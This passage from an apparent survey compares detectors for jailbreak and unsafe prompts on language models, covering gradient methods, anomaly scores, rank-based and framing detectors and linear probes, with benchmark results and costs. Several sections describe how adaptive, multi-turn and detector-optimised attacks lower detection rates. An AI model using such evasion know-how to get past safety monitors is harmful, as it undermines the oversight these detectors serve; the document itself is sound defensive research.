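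A slice stays in the detector if its gap is larger than 1. Since no cosine similarity can exceed 1, this requires the harmless prompts to have a negative average, which means that they tend to push those parameters the opposite way. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns pass, or roughly 200,000 slices. The score of a new prompt is its average cosine similarity over this set $K$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K}\cos\big(g_i(x), r_i\big)$$

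Suppose that a model had only three slices with two numbers each.

| Slice | Harmful prompts | Reference | Harmless prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) and (4, 4) | (3, 4) | (−4, −3) and (4, −3) | 0.99 − (−0.48) = 1.47 |
| 2 | (4, 2) and (4, 4) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) and (4, 3) | 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01 |
| 3 | (1, 2) and (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, −4) and (4, −3) | 0.89 − (−0.70) = 1.59 |

The detector ignores slice 2 because all four prompts have similar gradients there. If a new prompt has the gradient (4, 3) in both of the other slices, its cosine similarities are 0.96 and 0.60, and its score is 0.78. This is above the threshold of 0.25 that Xie and colleagues use, so the detector flags the prompt. A prompt with (4, −3) in slice 1 and (3, −4) in slice 3 has similarities of 0 and −0.80 and a score of −0.40, so the detector doesn't flag it.

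Choosing slices helps considerably. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. But the selection somewhat overstates how similar the harmful prompts' gradients are, because each gradient is included in the average it is compared with. Two gradients of equal length at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0 with each other but 0.71 with their average. With so few examples, some slices could pass by chance, and GradSafe's results do vary with the reference prompts.

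### The zero-shot and trained versions

The procedure above, GradSafe-Zero, requires no training. GradSafe-Adapt feeds the cosine similarities into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns from labelled prompts how much weight to give each slice.

Xie and colleagues compared GradSafe-Zero with commercial moderation services, with GPT-4 and Llama 2 prompted to judge each request, and with Llama Guard, a guard model built on Llama 2. The results are for models from 2023. The false-positive rates in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of unsafe and safe prompts.

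| Detector | ToxicChat: AUPRC | Recall | False-positive rate | XSTest: AUPRC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 14.5% | 0.3% | 0.779 | 43.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 83.1% | 7.1% | – | 97.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 2, prompted | – | 82.2% | 20.1% | – | 99.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 39.6% | 1.1% | 0.889 | 82.5% | 15.2% |
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.755 | 66.7% | 1.7% | 0.936 | 95.0% | 12.8% |

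This is impressive for a detector built from four prompts. Llama 2's gradients separate harmful from harmless requests far better than its answers do when it is asked whether a request is harmful. But a false-positive rate of 1.7% is high for a service where attacks are rare. The datasets also test jailbreak detection less than the paper's title suggests. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but the harmful half of XSTest consists of plain requests, and ToxicChat mixes some jailbreaks with many other kinds of toxic prompt.

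GradSafe-Adapt, trained on the other half of ToxicChat, raised the AUPRC to 0.816 and recall to 87.2%. Its false-positive rate also rose, to about 4.1%. With a fifth of the training data, it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

### Later gradient detectors

Cosine similarity treats opposite gradients as unlike, even if they involve the same parameters to the same degree. For example, (2, −1) and (−2, 1) have a cosine similarity of −1. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes GradSafe miss real similarities. Their detector, GradCoo, drops the signs, rescales the gradients within each component of the model, and compares a new prompt with harmless references as well as harmful ones. On Llama 2 it reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, both modestly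 better than GradSafe.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) runs GradSafe's method twice, with the replies "Sure" and "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The system then starts the model's answer with a refusal, so that the first words are safe however the model samples the rest. The paper reports 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, which holds for XSTest but not for ToxicChat. It calculates false positive rates as a share of all prompts, including harmful ones. As a share of harmless prompts alone, false positives fell from 12.8% to 6.0% on XSTest, with recall down from 95% to 91%, and rose from 1.7% to 2.7% on ToxicChat, with recall up from 66% to 73%. If everything else stayed the same, requiring a second match could only remove flags, so the increase must come from the new thresholds or reference prompts. Much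 of the difference from GradSafe on ToxicChat may therefore just be a different trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

### GradSafe on images and long conversations

Other groups' comparisons disagree about whether GradSafe or HiddenDetect performs better. Jiang and colleagues found that HiddenDetect performed much better. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports the opposite order on LLaVA with a different mix of attacks and harmless prompts, with 0.851 for GradSafe and 0.805 for HiddenDetect. A simple anomaly score computed from the activations beat both with 0.994. The ranking of GradSafe and HiddenDetect evidently depends on the test data, and neither result gives a reason to prefer gradients to activations in general.

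In September 2026, Sheta and Masoudi gave GradSafe a harder test in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, using 537 conversations in which people had spread a jailbreak over several turns. Minghong Fang, one of GradSafe's creators, is a co-author of the paper. GradSafe scored the user's messages in a sliding window, and each conversation received its highest window score.

With Llama 3.1 8B and windows of three messages, GradSafe reached an AUROC of 0.984 when the harmless conversations were 183 tidy examples written by another language model. Its AUROC fell to 0.761 when 2,000 real conversations from WildChat replaced them. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. A few of those flags may be correct, since some WildChat users paste in jailbreak templates, but the detector would still flag far too many conversations to be usable.

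Giving the detector more of the conversation made it worse. Scoring each message on its own gave an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.738 for all the user's messages at once. At a false-positive rate of 10%, recall was 50.8% for single messages and 32.0% for the whole history. Sheta and Masoudi attribute this to dilution, which fits how gradients arise. The gradient for a weight matrix $W$ is a sum over tokens:

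$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{t} \delta_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the vector that enters the matrix at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how the loss responds to the vector that comes out. Every harmless sentence adds its own terms to this sum and can turn the total away from the harmful reference. The same could happen when a single long prompt buries a harmful request in a document, although the experiment covered only conversations.

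Dilution can't be the whole explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, with reference gradients recomputed for that model, the AUROC was between 0.555 and 0.591 for every window size, and it was highest with the whole history. GradSafe also failed on Llama 3.1 against Crescendo, an automated jailbreak family that leads up to the harmful request over several turns. For 149 successful attacks, the AUROC was 0.502 with single messages and 0.305 with windows of three, where the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. The user's messages in these attacks are politely worded, and the harmful content appears mostly in the model's replies, which the detector didn't read. Llama Guard 3 did even worse under the same restriction, with an AUROC of 0.148 for windows of three, but its developers designed it to judge replies as well.

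*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues more broadly that detectors built on a fixed separation between groups, in gradients or activations, fail on harmless prompts with alarming keywords and on attacks optimised against the detector.

### Gradient Cuff: how easily an answer turns into a refusal

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a harmful prompt on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. They estimate it by sampling $N$ answers and searching each for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot":

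$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains a refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. The detector's first stage rejects a prompt if $f(x)$ is below 0.5, which means that the model refused more than half the time.

The second stage catches prompts that the model usually answers but could easily have refused. For this it needs the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the prompt's token vectors, not the model's parameters. An exact gradient is impossible here because searching a text for phrases has no derivative. Hu and colleagues instead add a small random vector to the vector of every token, sample a new set of answers, and record how much the refusal loss changes. Repeating this with $P$ random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_P$ gives the estimate

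$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x \oplus \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

where $x \oplus \mu u_i$ is the disturbed prompt and $\mu$, set to 0.02, controls the size of the disturbance. The detector flags the prompt if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

If the model refuses a jailbreak prompt in two of ten attempts, the refusal loss is 0.8, and the prompt passes the first stage. Suppose that after one small disturbance, the model refuses seven times out of ten, so the loss drops to 0.3. The term for that disturbance is (0.3 − 0.8)/0.02 = −25 times the random vector, which makes the estimated gradient large. A harmless prompt that the model never refuses, disturbed or not, has an estimated gradient of zero. The method's weakness is that a jailbreak that works just as reliably after every disturbance does too.

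Hu and colleagues tested the method on two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. They applied six jailbreak methods to 100 harmful instructions and took 100 harmless prompts from a public chatbot site. They used a separate set of harmless prompts to set the threshold, limiting false positives from both stages together to 5%. They counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it or the model refused, so the figures describe the whole system and would overstate the detector's own recall.

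| Defence | Llama 2: attacks stopped | False-positive rate | Vicuna: attacks stopped | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff, first stage only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Gradient Cuff, both stages | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 73.2% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 5.8% |

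SmoothLLM randomly alters the text of the prompt several times and combines the model's answers. Vicuna stopped 23.3% of the attacks without any defence, and Gradient Cuff improved on that greatly, with nearly all of the gain coming from its second stage. Llama Guard 2 did slightly better overall on Vicuna and led on four of the six jailbreak families, including AutoDAN, where it stopped 83.0% of attacks and Gradient Cuff stopped 49.2%. Gradient Cuff did better on GCG and on Base64-encoded requests. A test with 100 harmless prompts is too small to measure the very low false-positive rates an operator needs.

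Unlike Xie and colleagues, Hu and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers, using modified versions of three jailbreak methods. The share of PAIR attacks on Vicuna that the system stopped fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, even though PAIR sees only the system's responses. For TAP attacks on Llama 2, the share fell from 95.0% to 89.8%. In the other four combinations of model and method, it changed by no more than about one percentage point.

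### What gradients cost

Gradient Cuff samples ten answers to the original prompt and ten to each of ten perturbed versions, so a full check takes 110 answers. When Hu and colleagues generated them in parallel on Vicuna, running time rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and peak memory from 26 to 42 gigabytes. By comparison, most of the jailbreak guardrails benchmarked in the survey *SoK* (2025) add no more than about half a second.

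Prompts that fail the first stage need only ten answers, and Hu and colleagues put the extra time for them at 1.3 times the normal running time. But harmless prompts nearly always pass that stage, so almost all ordinary traffic would need the full 110 answers. Generating answers in parallel also requires spare capacity, which a busy server may not have.

GradSafe needs only one backward pass per prompt and no sampling. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the backward pass adds about 28 billion operations per token. By comparison, projecting one activation of 4,096 numbers onto a direction takes about 8,000 operations for the entire prompt.

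Chiniya and colleagues found that their detector added only 13 to 18 milliseconds to the time to the first word of the answer, which was 80 to 101 milliseconds without it. That is surprisingly little for a method that computes gradients for two replies, since each backward pass should take longer than the forward pass. Operators would do well to repeat the measurement with their own prompts before relying on it.

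Long prompts also take more memory, because a backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer for every token. The gradient has one number for each model parameter, which takes about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, although a detector can process it in parts. In a conversation, the sliding-window version of GradSafe needs another backward pass for each new message. A detector that uses a projection needs only one activation from each chosen layer and can discard the rest.

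Software that serves models to users normally runs only forward passes and discards the intermediate results that a backward pass needs. To add GradSafe, an operator would have to change that software or run a second copy of the model for detection. The second copy would take up hardware that could instead run a guard model, which needs no backward pass. Gradient Cuff also works without backward passes, but the serving software must accept altered token vectors in place of ordinary text.

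Some newer detectors use a similar signal in the model's output probabilities, which a forward pass already provides. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) puts an instruction to agree in front of the prompt and measures how confident the model is in the first token of its answer. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a model grade the prompt for harmfulness from 0 to 9 and uses the probabilities of the ten digits as the score.

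## Anomaly detectors: flagging what does not look like normal use

JBShield needs examples of each jailbreak family it has to catch, and there are none for families that attackers haven't invented yet. Anomaly detectors are meant to get around this. The builder measures what normal prompts look like, in their wording or in the activations they produce, and the detector flags any prompt that differs too much. In principle, it can catch new kinds of jailbreak.

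The methods differ in how much harmful material they use. Perplexity filters and the simplest distance scores can work with harmless prompts alone. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics and Learning to Detect also use plain harmful requests, which are easy to find in public collections, but no jailbreaks. FrameShield and the contrastive detectors train on some jailbreaks, so their results on "unseen" attacks depend on how different those attacks are from the ones used in training.

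### Perplexity: how predictable is the text?

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so it can also measure how predictable a finished text is. The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

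A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which an operator can set using only harmless prompts. Some versions, however, learn from attacks. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) put Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 perplexity detector in this group.

The perplexity filter works well on nonsense strings. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, describe the strings in GCG jailbreaks as gibberish that is often easy to detect. But a jailbreak in fluent English, or a plain harmful request such as how to hotwire a car, can have the same perplexity as an ordinary message. This helps explain why the perplexity filter that Hu and colleagues tested on a mix of jailbreak families stopped fewer than half of the attacks on Vicuna.

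Averaging over the whole text can also hide a short unpredictable string. If 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 follow 180 tokens with a perplexity of 10, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 16. A filter can score short stretches separately, but harmless prompts also contain unpredictable stretches, such as serial numbers, misspelt words or computer code.

### Mahalanobis distance: unusual combinations

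Activations contain more information than the predictability of the words, but a detector then needs a measure of how unusual a list of numbers is. The straight-line distance from the average treats every direction alike, even though harmless prompts vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

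where $\mu$ is the average of the harmless prompts and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose that a detector computes a score at each of two layers. For harmless prompts, both scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.9, so a prompt that scores high at one layer nearly always scores high at the other. If $a$ and $b$ are the two scores' deviations from the mean, counted in standard deviations, the formula becomes

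$$D_M^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2(0.9)ab + b^2}{1 - 0.9^2}$$

A prompt with the scores (0.6, 0.6) has $a = b = 1$, so $D_M^2 = 0.2/0.19$ and its distance is about 1.0. A prompt with (0.6, 0.4) has $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so $D_M^2 = 3.8/0.19 = 20$ and its distance is about 4.5. Each score is one standard deviation from its mean in both cases, but harmless prompts almost never have the second combination. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 59% of harmless prompts have a larger distance than the first prompt, and only one in 22,000 has a larger distance than the second.

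The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred prompts. Builders can pull the estimate towards a matrix without correlations (shrinkage) or compress the activations first.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* used a Mahalanobis distance as an anomaly score, computed at layer 16 using only 414 harmless prompts, all with images. On LLaVA it reached an AUROC of 0.994, beating GradSafe and HiddenDetect, a strong result for a method that had no harmful examples. However, the harmless test prompts were the remaining fifth of the same collection, so the detector was not tested on unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts.

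### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics: ranks at every layer

Distances in activation space also depend on the model and the layer, so they are hard to compare. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, from June 2026, replaces distances with ranks. Its detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. A quarter of the harmless prompts are questions that sound alarming.

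At every layer, MTK takes the activation at the prompt's last token and sorts all 1,600 references by their straight-line distance from it. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless references in the sorted list:

$$r_l(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{rank}_l(b_i)$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$ are those ten references at layer $l$. If the ten references closest to the prompt are all harmless, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 30 harmful references come first and ten harmless ones follow, the positions are 31 to 40 and the average is 35.5. On a model with 32 layers, every prompt becomes a list of 32 such averages.

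The idea is that a jailbreak contains a harmful request but gets the model to treat it as one it can answer, so the prompts with the most similar activations should change from layer to layer. A harmless prompt should stay near other harmless prompts throughout. For AutoDAN jailbreaks, MTK's developers found that the activations were closest to those of harmful requests around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards those of harmless requests after about layer 22.

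An isolation forest turns the list of averages into a single anomaly score. It consists of 500 random decision trees built only from the lists for harmless prompts, although the harmful references affect the ranks. Each tree splits the prompts at a random cut-off value in a randomly chosen layer, then repeats this within each group. A prompt with unusual values tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short average path through the trees means a high score.

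The table gives average AUROCs over ten jailbreak families. SelfDefend, the strongest alternative overall, asks GPT-3.5 to judge each prompt.

| Model | MTK | SelfDefend | HiddenDetect | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0.776 | 0.813 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.432 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.789 | 0.473 | 0.600 |
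| Vicuna 7B | 0.923 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.380 | 0.668 |

MTK is also more consistent than the others. Its lowest AUROC for any combination of model and family is 0.835. GradSafe's lowest is 0.012, meaning it almost always scored those jailbreaks below harmless prompts. None of these attacks targeted the detector. MTK's developers report that its recall against GCG attacks optimised to evade it is 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna.

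Stricter thresholds lower recall sharply, though MTK still catches more jailbreaks than HiddenDetect. On ordinary GCG jailbreaks, MTK caught 93% at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught 83%, 52% and 3% at the same rates. The tests used 500 harmless prompts per jailbreak family, and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt, so the figures at that rate are very rough.

The tests may also have been easier than they look. The paper says its reference and test prompts come from different datasets, but AdvBench supplied both some of the harmful references and the requests inside the test jailbreaks. OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, also supplied both references and test prompts. When the developers drew the references from one harmless and one harmful collection at a time, the AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.880, compared with 0.938 for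 the standard mix on three jailbreak families. An AUROC of 0.880 is still good, but the drop means an operator has to choose the references with some care.

### FrameShield: the request and its presentation

Some jailbreaks change only how a harmful request is presented, for example by setting it in a story. Farzam and colleagues call the request the goal and the presentation the framing. They borrow the distinction from research on human decisions, where "90% survival" and "10% mortality" describe the same fact but can lead people to choose differently. Their detector, FrameShield, is designed to isolate the framing and flag it if it is unusual, whatever the goal.

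To separate the two, they had GPT-4.1 write prompts that shared a goal but had different framings, and others that shared a framing but had different goals. The resulting collection, GoalFrameBench, has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and 89,000 with the same framing. Two small networks read the activations of an unchanged language model. One produces a goal vector $v_g$ and the other a framing vector $v_f$. Training minimises

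$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_g\cdot v_f)^2\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term pulls goal vectors together when the goals match and pushes them apart when they don't, and does the same for framing vectors. The second penalizes the goal and framing vectors for pointing the same way. The third ensures that the original activation can be rebuilt from both vectors together, so that the networks don't discard useful information.

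FrameShield then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance of the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It sorts the directions $u_i$ by the variance $\lambda_i$ of the harmless prompts along them, and drops the first $r$, which together account for 80% of the variance. The anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i>r} \frac{\big(u_i\cdot (v_f(x)-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance that ignores the directions in which harmless prompts vary most. In the example with two layer scores, the direction in which both scores rise together accounts for 95% of the variance, so FrameShield would drop it. The prompt at (0.6, 0.6) would then score 0, and the one at (0.6, 0.4) would score 20. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores expected if harmless prompts are normally distributed, which is 3.84 when one direction remains.

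The better version of FrameShield uses 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts to choose which layer to read. On GoalFrameBench, its accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.94 on eight language models, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield. Farzam and colleagues argue that the method should carry over to new goals because it relies only on framing, but their results support this for only some models. When they took the harmless references from some goal categories and the test prompts from others, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on both Llama 3 and Mistral, but fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B.

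A second comparison, on the jailbreaks used to build the collection, is harder to interpret. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, an accuracy of $a$ implies an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$. The results for Llama Guard and GradSafe fit this formula, but FrameShield's accuracy of 0.96 and F1 of 0.86 on Llama 3 do not. The detectors were evidently tested on different mixes of prompts, so FrameShield's higher accuracy is little evidence that it is the better detector.

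The idea of detecting jailbreaks by their framing also has a problem. Farzam and colleagues created some of their harmless prompts by putting a harmless goal into the framing of a harmful one, and a detector that measured only framing couldn't distinguish these from harmful prompts with the same framing. FrameShield may partly rely on information about the goal that remains in the framing vectors. The separation is incomplete on Llama 3, where the framing explains 22% of the variance in these vectors and the goal still explains 18%.

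### Learning to Detect: an autoencoder for layer scores

Liang and colleagues built their detector, Learning to Detect, for models that accept images as well as text. They first train a linear probe at every layer on 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful requests, all with matching images, to estimate the probability that a request is unsafe. They keep the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate on other requests of the same kinds. For each new prompt, the probes at these layers produce a list of probabilities, one per layer.

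These probabilities are higher on average for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts, but lower than for plain harmful requests. The groups overlap heavily at every layer, so no single layer's probability is a reliable signal. Liang and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the list of probabilities into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it only on 320 harmless prompts, so it learns which combinations of probabilities across layers are typical of such prompts and makes larger errors on other combinations.

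The anomaly score is the sum of squared errors. Suppose a prompt has probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2) at four layers, and the autoencoder reconstructs them as (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). The errors are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is 0 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42. The threshold for LLaVA is about 0.25, so the detector would flag this prompt.

The next table gives AUROCs for six kinds of jailbreak, none of which Liang and colleagues used in training.

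| Model | Learning to Detect, average | Learning to Detect, lowest | HiddenDetect, average | GradSafe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.823 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.941 |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.644 |

On each model, the method scored lowest on MML, an attack that GradSafe detected better. Both parts of the method contribute to its performance. When Liang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a rule that flagged a prompt if any layer's probability exceeded that layer's threshold, the average AUROC dropped to between 0.857 and 0.875. Feeding raw activations to the autoencoder performed even worse.

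The detector is also fast. Training took 14 seconds, and a check on LLaVA took 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.67 for HiddenDetect. But the thresholds allow about 10% false alarms, because Liang and colleagues set them at the 90th percentile of about 100 harmless prompts. The harmless test prompts came from a different collection than the harmless training prompts, but from the same collection as the prompts used to set the thresholds.

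### Unfamiliar prompts that are harmless

All these methods assume that harmful prompts are unusual and harmless ones are not, but in a real service many harmless prompts are unusual too. Because attacks are rare, a detector that flagged every unusual prompt would mostly flag harmless ones.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* demonstrated this problem with JailDAM, an earlier detector that trains an autoencoder only on harmless prompts, as represented by CLIP, a separate model for images and text. In its original test, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913, and 95% of its flags were correct. When harmless prompts from unfamiliar fields were added, including questions about medical images, the AUROC fell to 0.706 and only 57% of the flags were correct, although JailDAM still caught about the same share of attacks.

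Their solution is to measure how close a prompt is to harmful examples as well as to harmless ones. One version, MCD, compares Mahalanobis distances:

$$s(x) = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{harmless}} D_M(x, d) \;-\; \min_{d\,\in\,\text{harmful}} D_M(x, d)$$

where each $d$ is a dataset with its own mean and covariance. A question about an X-ray might be at a distance of 12 from the nearest harmless dataset and 15 from the nearest harmful one. A detector that looks only at the first number could flag it as very unusual. Its contrastive score is −3, which means that it is closer to the harmless data, however unusual it may be. The other version, KCD, uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless and harmful examples. Both first compress the activations from a middle layer to 256 numbers with a small trained network.

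The researchers trained the detectors on about 2,000 examples, including two families of jailbreaks from one large collection, and tested them on a third family from it along with other data. They also gave JailDAM a second autoencoder trained on harmful examples, to check whether contrast alone would help. These are the averages for LLaVA, with MCD and KCD at the best of three layers:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
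|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless examples only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a contrastive score | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The contrast clearly helps, even for JailDAM, and MCD adds only about 5.5% to the time of a forward pass and KCD about 4%. But the false-positive rates, which were 17.8% to 25.2% on Qwen2.5-VL depending on the version and layer, are still much too high for most services. The researchers suggest that an operator could set a stricter threshold, and they take the high AUROC as evidence that recall would stay high. That doesn't follow, because two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can have very different recall at a low false-positive rate.

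Detectors can also flag harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. MTK's developers tested this with prompts from OR-Bench, after setting each detector to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. MTK flagged only 2% of the OR-Bench prompts, HiddenDetect 6%, GradSafe 9%, Gradient Cuff 12% and SelfDefend 55%. MTK had an advantage because its references included 200 OR-Bench prompts. When the other detectors also received such examples, nearly all of them raised fewer false alarms, but most also caught fewer jailbreaks. The test left out prompts that the language model refused, which are probably the hardest for a detector that reads the model's activations. On harmless image prompts that resemble harmful ones, MTK flagged 1.4% with LLaVA and 7.3% with Qwen-VL, while six other detectors flagged between 11.5% and 44.5%.

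Detectors can also miss harmful prompts that look normal. MCD and KCD both failed on jailbreaks spread over several turns, in which the early requests seem harmless and the intent emerges gradually. Adding five to ten examples of these attacks to the training data greatly improved detection without much harm to the results on other data. So the detectors can adapt quickly to a new kind of attack, but only after someone has noticed it.

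## Small probes against guard models on open models

Anomaly detectors are designed to work with few or no harmful examples, whereas trained probes learn from thousands of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. Guard models learn from the same kind of data, so researchers can compare the two directly. Several groups have done so on openly released models, and in most of their main results the probe outperforms the guard model or comes close. Much of the probe's success depends on what it and the guard model were each trained to do.

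### Logistic regression on activations

A linear probe is a logistic regression whose inputs are the numbers in an activation $z$:

$$s = w_0 + w\cdot z, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $w$ contains the learned weights, $w_0$ is a learned constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. The builder runs $N$ labelled prompts through the model, saves their activations, and adjusts the probe's weights to minimise

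$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. This loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. A penalty on large weights, called regularisation, makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training set. The model's own weights don't change.

The score $s$ is a projection onto a direction, as in the simplest detectors, but training finds a different direction than subtracting averages does. In the earlier example, the harmful activations were (4, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 3), and the harmless ones were (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0). Difference-in-means gave the direction (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), along which the closest harmful and harmless prompts are 2.33 apart. With very little regularisation, logistic regression approaches (0.51, 0.69, 0.51), which widens that gap to 2.92. This direction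 gives the most weight to the second number, the only one that doesn't vary within either group. With weights of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 and a constant of −7.25, a new prompt at (2, 3, 0) has a score of 1.75 and a probability of 0.85.

### Choosing a layer and combining the tokens

Builders usually choose which layer to probe by trial. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, with a different split each time. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained linear probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 10 and 24, the F1 score on test prompts varied only from 83.2% to 85.2%. Layer 12 did best on the validation prompts and layer 10 on the test prompts.

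In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Qwen3-4B, and the middle layers again did best. They say this is because early layers mostly represent wording and grammar, while the last layers turn the model's representation into a next-token prediction.

The probe also has to turn the activations of many tokens into a single score. It can read only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest score of any token. An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

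$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\theta_v\cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_q\cdot h_j}}$$

The vector $\theta_v$ scores each token's activation $h_t$, and $\theta_q$ determines that token's share $a_t$ of the total. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 6, their average is 2, but with shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 the result is 4.8. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention probes and two kinds of average worked best, while probes that read only the last token consistently did poorly. They think this is because the evidence they were looking for is often spread over the whole conversation.

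### Neural-network and polynomial probes

A linear probe weighs each activation separately, so it can't learn a rule in which the effect of one activation depends on another. Suppose harmful prompts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups.

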